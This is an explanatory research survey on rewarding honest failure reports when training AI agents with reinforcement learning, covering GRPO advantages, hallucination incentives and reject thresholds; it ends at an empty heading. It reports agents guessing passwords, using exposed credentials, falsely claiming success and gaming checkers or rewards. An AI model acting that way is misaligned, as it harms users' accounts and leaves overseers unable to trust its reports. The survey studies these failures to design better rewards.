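# Crediting Honest Failure Reports in Reinforcement-Learning Rewards for Agents

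## What a failure report is and how reinforcement learning scores an agent

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and making higher-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use it to train agents, which are language models that use tools to run commands, click through web pages and edit files, often over dozens of steps. The score usually comes from an automatic check that gives 1 if the task is done and 0 otherwise. Under this binary grading, an agent that truthfully reports that it could not finish earns 0, the same as an agent that falsely claims to have finished. Researchers have therefore proposed rewards that give some credit for the truthful report. The credit has to be large enough to encourage honest reports but small enough that the agent still tries to finish the task, and the scoring method has to distinguish honest reports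 from excuses.

*From RL to IRL* (Mishra, 2026), a conference talk on training web-browsing agents at the Amazon AGI Lab, shows an agent that has to enter an amount in an expense form and submit it. The agent types the correct amount and clicks the button, but lands on a sign-in page because its login session has expired. It does not know the password. Its displayed reasoning reads "I can infer the account password", and it tries one. When that fails, it decides that the guess was probably close and tries again. It then decides not to hand over to the user and keeps going until the site blocks the account.

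That recording comes from an early stage of training. In a recording from a later stage, the agent meets the same sign-in page, recognizes that the credentials have expired and hands control to the user. A second model playing the user signs in, and the agent finds the amount still in the form and goes on to submit it. Both recordings were chosen for a talk, so they show that both behaviors occur but not how often. They also don't isolate the effect of any reward for handing off, since Mishra credits the change to a combination of measures, including more realistic practice environments and penalties for dangerous steps along the way.

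### How an attempt can end

A failure report is a statement by the agent that it did not or cannot complete the task. Ideally it names the blocker, meaning the obstacle that stops the task. With the expired session in the way, the expense task can end like this:

- Real success: the expense is in the system, for instance because the user signed in again when the agent asked.
- Truthful failure report: the agent states that it has not submitted the expense, because the session expired and it has no password.
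- Lazy report: the agent gives up on something it could have done with reasonable effort. Had the page merely loaded slowly, "the form is broken" would be a lazy report, since a refresh would have fixed it.
- False success claim: the agent announces that the expense has gone through while the form still sits behind the sign-in page.
- Unauthorized workaround: the agent guesses passwords, or uses a colleague's login that it finds in a file.

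An agent can also run out of steps without reporting anything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents that sometimes should not act, does not count a silent halt as declining the task. That seems right, because the user learns nothing from it.

All-or-nothing grading gives a reward of 1 for real success and 0 for everything else, except workarounds that produce the required result. If an agent guesses the password and files the expense, a checker that looks only at the final state gives it full reward. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models as agents on simulated cases in which a patient needs help getting care. In 254 of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, the agent broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a permission it needed. A reward based only on the outcome would have given all 921 runs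 the same score.

A failed attempt earns 0 whether the agent admits the failure or claims success, although users care a great deal about the difference. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used text patterns to sort 1,730 failed runs of customer-service agents by their closing message. In 616 runs the agent claimed to have completed an action that had not happened, in 753 it acknowledged that it could not finish, and 361 were ambiguous. All the runs had the same reward. The text patterns agreed with human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200. However, they match only wording, and a lazy report uses the same words as a truthful one, so the 753 may well include both.

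The false claims are common enough to take seriously. In the patient-care cases, Vasudevan and colleagues found that 233 of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion (32%) came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes. That share is approximate because the human reviewers who labeled the summaries agreed with each other only moderately.

An agent can also report a failure honestly after leaving the user worse off. Liu and colleagues describe an agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels first, discovers that no suitable seat exists, and tells the user so. The message is truthful, but the user now has no flight, and a scheme that rewards the message alone would still reward the agent.

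*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a good report contains. Coding agents in the study had a tool for handing a stuck task to a human by filing a ticket, with fields for the blocker, the evidence for it, the recovery attempts, the help needed and the condition for resuming work. For the expense form, the agent might report that it entered the amount but submitted nothing, that the session expired, and that it can press Submit once the user signs in. A language model that judged the tickets found that they almost always named the blocker and the help needed, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's own progress and whether it had verified its work, which the next person needs to know to pick the work up.

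### Why the attempt failed

The same failure report can be justified or lazy depending on why the agent failed, so it helps to distinguish tasks that are impossible, tasks that the environment blocks, and tasks that the model lacks the skill to do.

An impossible task has no correct completion. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. A blocked task is valid, but something in the environment prevents the agent from finishing it. The expired session is one such blocker. Another, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues use as their main illustration, is a bug in a source folder that the agent has no permission to write to. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) produces blocked tasks automatically by running several agents on a solvable task, finding the tools that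 every successful run used, and removing those tools.

A failure comes from a lack of skill when the task and environment are fine and someone else could succeed, but this model can't, or can't yet. The patient-care benchmark is a clear example, because its builders verified before testing that each case had a safe route to every required outcome. When they gave two of the models such a route, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. These models could mostly carry out a plan but had trouble finding one.

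Chen, Hayashi and colleagues formalize this distinction. Feasibility, $f(\tau) \in \{0,1\}$, is a property of the task: whether its requirements and the available environment support a proper completion. Success, $c(\tau, M, H) \in \{0,1\}$, also depends on the model $M$ and its harness $H$, the software that connects the model to its tools. Impossible and blocked tasks both have $f = 0$, while a task beyond the model's skill has $f = 1$ and $c = 0$.

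This matters for rewards because a task designer can know $f$. Whoever removed the tool or expired the session knows what a correct report should name. A skill failure has no such reference answer, because whether the agent "could have done it with reasonable effort" depends on the model at that moment in training. A report that was honest at the start of a run may reflect too little effort a thousand updates later.

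When the agent stops also matters, at least for blocked tasks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues mark the step in each run at which the agent has collected enough evidence that only outside help will work. For example, a refused write is enough evidence only once the agent has also checked who owns the folder. Stopping before that step is a premature handoff, which is also a lazy report, as defined above, when a retry would have cleared the fault. Continuing after it is over-persistence. Agents reached that step after about 7.5 steps on average, out of a budget of 80. On blockers that needed outside help, 98.6% of runs collected the evidence, but a third of all runs still used the whole budget.

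### Refusals, confidence and self-correction

Several behaviors resemble failure reports. One is refusal on safety grounds, in which the model decides not to pursue a harmful goal, typically one it could pursue. A failure report, by contrast, can concern a task nobody objects to, such as filing an expense. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction between declining malicious requests and abandoning a well-intentioned task partway through.

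An agent can attach a stated confidence ("70% likely to work") to an attempt or to a report, and that estimate does not determine what the agent does next. In the terminal tasks of Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, a baseline agent identified the true blocker on 54 of 64 tasks but met the full standard on only 26. That standard requires the agent to make up no result, formally decide on its own to stop, and give the correct reason. An agent that notes a problem in its reasoning and continues anyway has not reported anything. The same paper describes a serious instance from OpenAI's investigation of the 2026 attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorized, and the activity continued.

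Self-correction means finding an error and fixing it, so when it works, the model succeeds and has no failure to report. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from failure disclosure. Two models can be equally wrong even if only one admits it. The paper studies single answers to puzzles rather than agents with tools, as does most research on abstention. Abstention means declining to answer a question ("I don't know") and is the closest thing to a failure report, but a model that abstains has usually changed nothing in the world beforehand.

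### From a score to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next actions given everything so far. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the task, each action, and everything the environment returned. An outcome reward is one number for the whole trajectory, based on how it ended. The advantage is how far that reward is above or below some baseline for the same task. Training makes actions more likely if their trajectory had a positive advantage and less likely if it had a negative one.

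Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, takes it from the other attempts. The policy attempts one task $G$ times, and attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j .$$

Standard GRPO then divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs. Every token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote in the attempt receives the same advantage. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) applies this across all the turns of an agent's trajectory, so typing the correct amount gets the same credit or blame as guessing the password ten steps later.

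Suppose eight attempts at the expense form all fail. Four guess passwords until the site blocks the account, two falsely claim that the expense went through, one runs out of steps, and one truthfully reports the expired session. The table shows the advantages before any division by the spread.

| Ending | Attempts | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Reward if a report pays 0.3 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
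| Password guessing, account blocked | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.0375 |
| False success claim | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.0375 |
| Out of steps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.0375 |
| Truthful failure report | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.2625 |

Under all-or-nothing grading, the mean reward is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the eight attempts. If the one attempt that reports failure earns a reward of 0.3, the mean is 0.3/8 = 0.0375. The report's reward is 0.2625 above the mean and each other attempt's is 0.0375 below it, so the update makes reporting more likely and what the other attempts did slightly less likely. A lazy report would be reinforced just as much if the scorer couldn't tell it from an honest one. If none of the eight attempts contains a report, or all eight do, the rewards are equal and every advantage is 0 again.

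*The Halt Vector* (2026), which trains reasoning models on groups of eight attempts, calls a problem "dead" when all eight get the same score. *T1* (2026), which trains agents on long terminal tasks, reports that such groups are the common case on hard tasks. It gives this as one reason for preferring PPO, an older algorithm in which a separately trained predictor of the reward supplies the baseline. With PPO, a group of failures can still update the model. But the truthful report and the false claim both end with a reward of 0, so PPO gives the truthful report no more credit than the false claim.

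The truthful report's advantage falls when another attempt succeeds. Suppose the agent guesses the password correctly in one of the eight attempts and the expense goes through. All-or-nothing grading gives that attempt a reward of 1, so the mean rises to 0.125 and the attempt's advantage is +0.875. The truthful report gets −0.125, the same as the false claims. Training then makes the agent more likely to guess passwords and less likely to report failure.

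Feng and colleagues observed this push on single answers from small models that learned to combine four numbers to reach a target. In all 517 relevant groups with mixed results, the credit counted against failure reports. When they stopped the credit from applying to the report's text in a pilot with three pairs of runs, the rate of admitted failures rose by 0.19 on average. However, the push doesn't seem to dominate, since half of 20 ordinary training runs ended with more admissions than the starting model and half with fewer.

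A reward of 0.3 for the report would make its advantage positive in the lucky-guess group (+0.1375), but the guess would still have an advantage of +0.8375, and only a separate penalty for the workaround would change that. In a group with three successes, the mean is 0.4125, so the report would have an advantage of −0.1125 even with the reward. GRPO reinforces a report when its reward exceeds the group's mean. This comparison creates the attempt threshold, the probability of success above which trying earns more reward on average than reporting.

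## The argument that all-or-nothing grading teaches guessing

All-or-nothing grading sets the attempt threshold at zero. A failure report earns nothing, so even a tiny chance of success makes another attempt worth more on average. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the same fact to explain hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states as if they were true. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that the first stage of training makes some such errors inevitable, and that the errors persist through later training because almost every influential test scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Their argument is about single answers, and only parts of it apply to agents.

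### Errors that begin in pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, usually by predicting the next word. False statements in that text would explain some false outputs, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to error-free text will typically still produce errors.

The proof compares generating statements with sorting them into valid and false ones. In the sorting test, half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are random picks from a set $E$ of plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The result is

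$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta ,$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is its share of sorting mistakes, and $V$ is the set of valid statements. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the total they have in the training distribution.

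If the model classifies a falsehood as valid, it generates that falsehood with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice the falsehood's $1/(2|E|)$ share of the test. If the model classifies some valid statements as false, it gives each of them a probability below the cutoff. When $\delta$ is small, the model must put about as much total probability below the cutoff as the training distribution does. The valid statements there have a combined probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, since each has at most $1/|E|$, and the rest of the total goes to falsehoods.

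For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.005. Nobody can sort birthdays that never appeared in the training text, so the sorting error is large. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts a correction of $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. This is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.015 for a hundred million, so the bound is useful only for large datasets. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

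Hallucination need not be permanent. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and later training could in principle move a model toward that behavior. The theorem establishes only that reinforcement learning begins with a model that often gives a plausible guess when it does not know a fact.

### Why guessing gets the highest score

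Kalai and colleagues read the scoring rules of ten benchmarks featured on popular leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how they treat abstention. Nine grade each response, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates chat responses on a ten-point scale. Even there, a response that doesn't help the user would get 3 or 4 points, while a "fair" response with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Ten is a small sample, though developers compete on these benchmarks. The larger collections behind the leaderboards contain some tests in which "I don't know" is the correct answer.

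Under such grading, at least one possible guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Let $p_r$ be the probability, given the information available to the model, that the grader accepts response $r$. The expected score of $r$ is then $p_r$, and the expected score of abstaining is 0. The grader accepts at least one of the finitely many possible responses, so the probabilities $p_r$ add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be greater than 0. In the birthday example, a random date has an expected score of 1/365.

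OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, higher than both.

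The proof explains why a model would answer when all-or-nothing grading punishes withholding, but it doesn't explain why the model would sound certain. A grader that checks only for the right date gives "probably 7 March, but I'm unsure" the same score as "7 March". The unwarranted confidence in many hallucinations therefore needs some further explanation.

### Stating the penalty in the question

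Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target $t$ in each question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and announces that a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs $\lambda = t/(1-t)$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has the expected score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} ,$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. A target of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9. A target of 0 is ordinary all-or-nothing grading, and the instruction would then be to make a best guess.

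Penalties for wrong answers are much older than language models. India's engineering entrance exams have them, and earlier versions of the American SAT did too. The proposal differs by stating the penalty to the model and adding it to established benchmarks instead of creating another hallucination test. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often and one that rarely does can each be best for some value of it, and developers will disagree about which value is fair. Stating the penalty lets one model be best at every value by adjusting how often it abstains. The researchers call this behavioral calibration, and it can be checked from error rates without asking the model for a probability.

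Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for publication in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The paper keeps the pretraining theorem, the short proof and the survey of ten benchmarks. The proposal is now called "open rubric", and the paper adds an equivalent description in which errors carry no penalty and abstaining earns $t$. The main addition is an experiment on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models. The researchers tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives mean scores without and with the safeguard.

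| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Errors cost 1, scoring not stated | Errors cost 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for errors, it raised every score, whether or not the question stated the penalty. So the penalty itself reverses the incentive. Stating the penalty has a separate benefit, since all four models scored higher when they knew the penalty for an error, even without the safeguard. Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helps under an open rubric with no penalty, but there they used a different procedure that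 picks the better of two answers and never abstains, so the result is weak evidence about abstention.

The models adjusted too little. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by abstaining on everything. They had received no special training on these instructions, so the result does not show how well training could fix the problem.

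A smaller comparison in the same paper shows how much accuracy a model gives up by abstaining. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and abstained on 63.2%. When told to always make its best guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and abstained on 1.5%. Guessing added about 6 correct answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions, and the extra correct answers raised its accuracy above o4-mini's.

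Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't.

### From benchmark scores to training rewards

A benchmark score doesn't change a model's weights, and OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The *Nature* paper instead describes an indirect effect. Developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by benchmark results, so they tend to reject a method that makes a model more careful but lowers its accuracy. This is plausible, and the safeguard experiment shows the kind of choice a developer would face, but neither version of the paper measures how often developers make that choice.

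The link between all-or-nothing grading and guessing is more direct in reinforcement learning, because the reward often follows the same rule as the benchmark. The standard reward for short factual questions is all-or-nothing, so the short proof applies to the reward itself, and a policy that maximizes that reward never abstains.

However, the proof describes the best possible policy, and training may not reach it. Suppose a model guesses a birthday at random in all eight attempts of a GRPO group. The chance that at least one guess is right is $1 - (364/365)^8$, or about 2.2%. In the other 97.8% of groups, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Under all-or-nothing grading, the advantage of an abstention is the negative of the group's success rate, before any division by the standard deviation of the rewards. It is about −0.5 on a question that the model gets right half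 the time and close to 0 on a hopeless one. The pressure against abstaining is therefore strongest where a guess has a decent chance of being right. If all-or-nothing rewards teach a model to guess on hopeless questions, the habit must mostly spread from easier ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether guessing spreads under all-or-nothing grading. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and poorly calibrated after it. That fits the argument, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grading rule from everything else that changed. In the small models Feng and colleagues studied, training on outcomes alone raised the rate of admitted failures about as often as it lowered it.

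### An all-or-nothing reward that pays for abstention

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with a reward that is also all-or-nothing but discouraged guessing. Under their binary retrieval-augmented reward, a second language model compares the whole response with documents from the web. The reward is 1 if that model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer.

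After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. Of the PopQA questions it did answer, it got 40.2% right, up from 22.3% before the training. On GPQA that share was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. Correct answers fell slightly, from about 20% to 18% of all PopQA questions. When the prompt required a best guess, the model's accuracy was the same as before or slightly better, so the training had not erased its knowledge of the facts.

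So rewards of only 0 and 1 don't by themselves teach guessing. The decisive matter is whether abstention gets the 0 or the 1.

| Scoring rule | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | What earns the most on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | Always answer |
| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | Always abstain, unless certain |
| Confidence target of 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −3 | Answer if more than 75% likely to be right |

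As the table shows, this reward has the reverse problem. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, and an abstention earns 1, so a policy that maximized the reward alone could abstain on everything. What prevented this was a second term in the training objective, a KL penalty, which deducts more the further the model's behavior moves from that of the starting model. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the objective has a known exact solution:

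$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} .$$

Here $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to question $x$, and $r$ is the reward. Correct answers and abstentions both have $r = 1$, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and keeps the ratio between them fixed, while wrong answers almost disappear. If the starting model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 30% of the time, and abstains 10% of the time, then without the wrong answers it would be correct 86% of the time and abstain 14%. If it starts out correct 2% of the time, wrong 90%, and abstaining 8%, it would be correct 20% of the time and abstain 80%. Real training only approximates this, and the model has to generalize to new questions, but the calculation explains how a reward that gives full credit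 for abstention can preserve most correct answers.

It also explains why the result is fragile. In one set of runs with a KL weight of 0.001, the model earned reward by writing very short, uninformative responses, and its ratings on general chat fell. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training whenever a version of the model lost more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability.

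No run repeated the training with abstention scored 0 and everything else the same, so the contrast with ordinary grading rests more on arithmetic than on a controlled comparison. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests the point more directly with ternary rewards, which give abstention its own value. It reports that changing this value trades off accuracy against avoiding wrong answers.

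### From single answers to agents

SWE-bench, one of the ten benchmarks in the survey, tests coding agents on real bug reports. An agent passes if its patch, a set of changes to the code, passes the project's tests. As Kalai and colleagues point out, this scoring doesn't distinguish an incorrect patch from a statement of uncertainty. Agents therefore have the same incentive to keep guessing. For the agent with the expired session, a password guess with a 1% chance of working has an expected reward of 0.01, while a truthful failure report earns 0. Better tools don't remove the incentive, because when a search or command finds nothing useful, a guess still earns at least as much as a report.

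But a model can't both answer a question and abstain on it, whereas an agent can submit its best patch and state that two tests still fail. If the checker only runs the patch, that statement doesn't affect the reward, so all-or-nothing grading doesn't discourage honest reporting. It does discourage stopping early. If extra steps aren't penalized, an agent maximizes its reward by trying until the budget runs out. This resembles the over-persistence that Chen, Zhao and colleagues measured, although their study doesn't show that training rewards caused it.

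Agents also often see their own failures. A model that guesses a birthday gets no feedback before it answers, but an agent may have seen a failed test or a sign-in page by the time it writes its closing message. A success claim is then almost certainly false, and an accurate checker gives it 0, the same as an honest failure report. The short proof does not apply to impossible tasks, because it assumes that the grader accepts some response. On those tasks, guessing and reporting failure both earn 0. So the argument is a better explanation of why agents keep trying than of why they lie about the result.

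An unreliable checker changes that. If it accepts 2% of false success claims, such a claim earns 0.02 on average and beats the truthful report even on an impossible task. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept wrong answers, particularly long ones. An agent can also write code that produces the outputs the tests check for without fixing the bug. If a false claim is accepted, it counts against the truthful report in its group, just as the lucky password guess did. A confidence target doesn't solve this, because the reward depends on the probability of passing the check, and an agent that can fool the checker is right to be confident of passing.

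Agents can also do damage before they report failure. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that grading responses only as correct, wrong or abstained treats all errors as equally bad. That is tolerable for trivia questions, but an agent's errors range from misspelling a file name to canceling a flight. An agent that reports failure after locking the user's account should earn less than one that makes the same report without having locked it.

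It would also not be enough to score an agent's closing message the way Chen, Asai and colleagues score an answer, with a 1 whenever it contains nothing false. "I did not submit the expense" is true whether the agent spent 80 steps on the form or none. A truthful failure report would get the same reward as a finished task, so only the KL penalty would discourage the agent from reporting failure on every task. Their experiments all use single responses, so they don't show whether that penalty would be enough.

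## How much a failure report should pay

A failure report should earn a smaller reward than a finished task and a larger one than a false claim of success. That leaves a wide range, and the right reward within it depends mostly on what the agent can find out before it reports. An agent that must report without knowing whether it succeeded needs different rewards from one that can try the task and read the error message first.

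### The attempt threshold and Chow's rule

Suppose that a success earns 1, a failure report earns $a$, and a wrong result that the agent presents as a success earns $w$. An attempt with probability $p$ of success earns $p + (1-p)w$ on average, so attempting beats reporting when

$$p > \frac{a-w}{1-w} .$$

The right-hand side is the attempt threshold. It is the fraction of the way the report's reward lies from the reward for a wrong result to the reward for a success. If the rewards are 1 for a success, 0.3 for a report and 0 for a wrong result, the threshold is 0.3. Lowering the reward for a wrong result to −1 raises the threshold to 0.65, because 0.3 is 65% of the way from −1 to 1.

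Different sets of rewards can set the same threshold, as the two versions of the proposal by Kalai and colleagues do, because only the position of the abstention reward between the rewards for wrong and correct answers matters. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a third version, in which a correct answer to a factual question scores $1-\tau$, a wrong one scores $-\tau$ and abstention scores 0. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the rewards in the prompt without training the model on them, and its main setting gives 0.4 for abstention.

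| Price list | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Attempt threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Announced payoffs of Zong and colleagues | 1 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Confidence target of 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| Open rubric at 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Terven and colleagues, $\tau = 0.75$ | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

The scale of the rewards can still matter in training. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes any constant added to all the rewards, and group normalization removes any common factor. With both steps, a given attempt would get the same advantage under all three lists with a threshold of 0.75. Without group normalization, the list with the −3 penalty produces advantages four times as large as the other two, so a KL penalty of fixed weight restrains the model less.

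Setting $a = 0$ and $w = -\lambda$ gives a threshold of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the same relation that Kalai and colleagues use for their confidence targets. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters and can reject a smudged character instead of guessing. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings to find the best system, and his 1970 paper examined the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Hellman and Raviv (1970) summarized the result in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, writing that the best policy is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a fixed threshold determined by the relative penalties for error and rejection.

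Chow also related the error rate to the rejection rate. Suppose the machine raises its threshold slightly above $t$ and so rejects an extra share $dR$ of the characters. It was reading those correctly with probability $t$, so its error rate falls by $(1-t)\,dR$. Adding up these changes gives the error rate from the rejection rates, without anyone checking the machine's readings.

Both results assume that the machine's probabilities are correct. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, note that Chow also treated all errors as equally costly, a restriction that later work removed. The assumption about probabilities is harder to remove. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and gets a better tradeoff from a separate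 threshold for each class. An agent that overestimates its chance of success on spreadsheets but not on web forms might likewise need different thresholds for the two. Terven and colleagues note that their scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its probability of success. Training may also fail to reach the correct threshold. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) uses the same threshold and analyzes how a learner can still abstain on questions it should answer.

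*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies Chow's rule to agents with tools. The agents answer questions about hospital records by querying a database, reading the results and revising the query. A separate classifier reads the transcript, estimates the probability that the final answer is right, and withholds the answer if the estimate is below a threshold set by the penalty for an error. The paper uses penalties of 1, 4 and 9, which give thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

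With a penalty of 1, the full system raised the average score of an agent built on GPT-4o (2024) from 0.08 to 0.24. It delivered answers to 55% of the questions instead of 84%, and 69% of those answers were right instead of 54%. With a penalty of 9, the agent scored −3.02 on its own and 0.03 with the system, which is what it would score by refusing every question. The classifier's estimate exceeded 0.9 on only three of the 2,101 test questions, so the agent was of almost no use with that penalty.

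Declining every question scores 0.03 because about 3% of the questions have no answer in the database, and declining gets 1 on those and 0 on the rest. If a question has probability $\varepsilon$ of being unanswerable, declining it scores $\varepsilon$ on average. The threshold then becomes $(\lambda+\varepsilon)/(1+\lambda)$, as Song and colleagues note. This is the general formula with $a = \varepsilon$.

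### Agents that can try before they report

An agent filling in the expense form can press Submit, land on the sign-in page and then report the problem. Chow's rule has no term for a report made after an attempt, because the machine never tries to read a character it rejects. The extensions below are elementary arithmetic, not published results, although parts of them closely resemble published work.

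Let $c$ be the cost of the effort that an attempt takes, in the same units as the reward. If the agent always notices a failure and then reports it, trying earns $p + (1-p)a - c$ on average. Reporting at once earns $a$. Trying is better when

$$p > \frac{c}{1-a} .$$

The penalty for a wrong result doesn't affect the threshold, because this agent never submits one. If effort subtracts 0.05 from the reward, the threshold is about 0.07 when a report earns 0.3 and 0.5 when it earns 0.9. If a report earns more than 0.95, the agent does best to give up even on a task it is certain to finish.

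When effort carries no penalty, the threshold is zero for any report reward below 1, because the agent can try first and still report if it fails. Rewarding failure reports therefore doesn't make an agent lazy by itself. The incentive to report without trying comes from the effort penalty, which matters more when the report reward is high because success then adds less. If a report earns 0.9, success adds only 0.1, and an effort penalty of 0.05 cancels half of that gain.

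Developers sometimes penalize effort on purpose by deducting a little reward for each step or word. Discounting, which counts later rewards for less, has a similar effect. A discount of 0.1% per step takes about 5% off a reward that arrives 50 steps later. A step limit can also discourage effort, because an agent that tries for too long may run out of steps before it reports. Without any of these, a model may still learn to give up because a report is much easier to produce than a finished task.

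*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models the same problem as one between an employer and a worker. The agent makes an effort only if the expected bonus for success, multiplied by the increase in the chance of success from effort, is at least the cost of the effort. For an agent that could report instead, the bonus for success is $1-a$ and effort raises the chance of success from 0 to $p$, so the condition is $p(1-a) \ge c$, which is the same threshold.

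All this depends on the agent noticing when it has failed. If it can't tell, a failed attempt ends in a wrong result and earns $w$, and the general formula returns with the effort cost added:

$$p > \frac{a-w+c}{1-w} .$$

Many tasks fall between these cases. Suppose a report earns 0.3, a wrong result earns −1 and effort reduces the reward by 0.05. An agent should then try only if its chance of success is above 0.07 when it notices every failure, about 0.32 when it notices four out of five, and 0.675 when it notices none. Missing even one failure in five raises the threshold considerably, so a severe error penalty discourages trying unless the agent can check its own work.

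### False success claims

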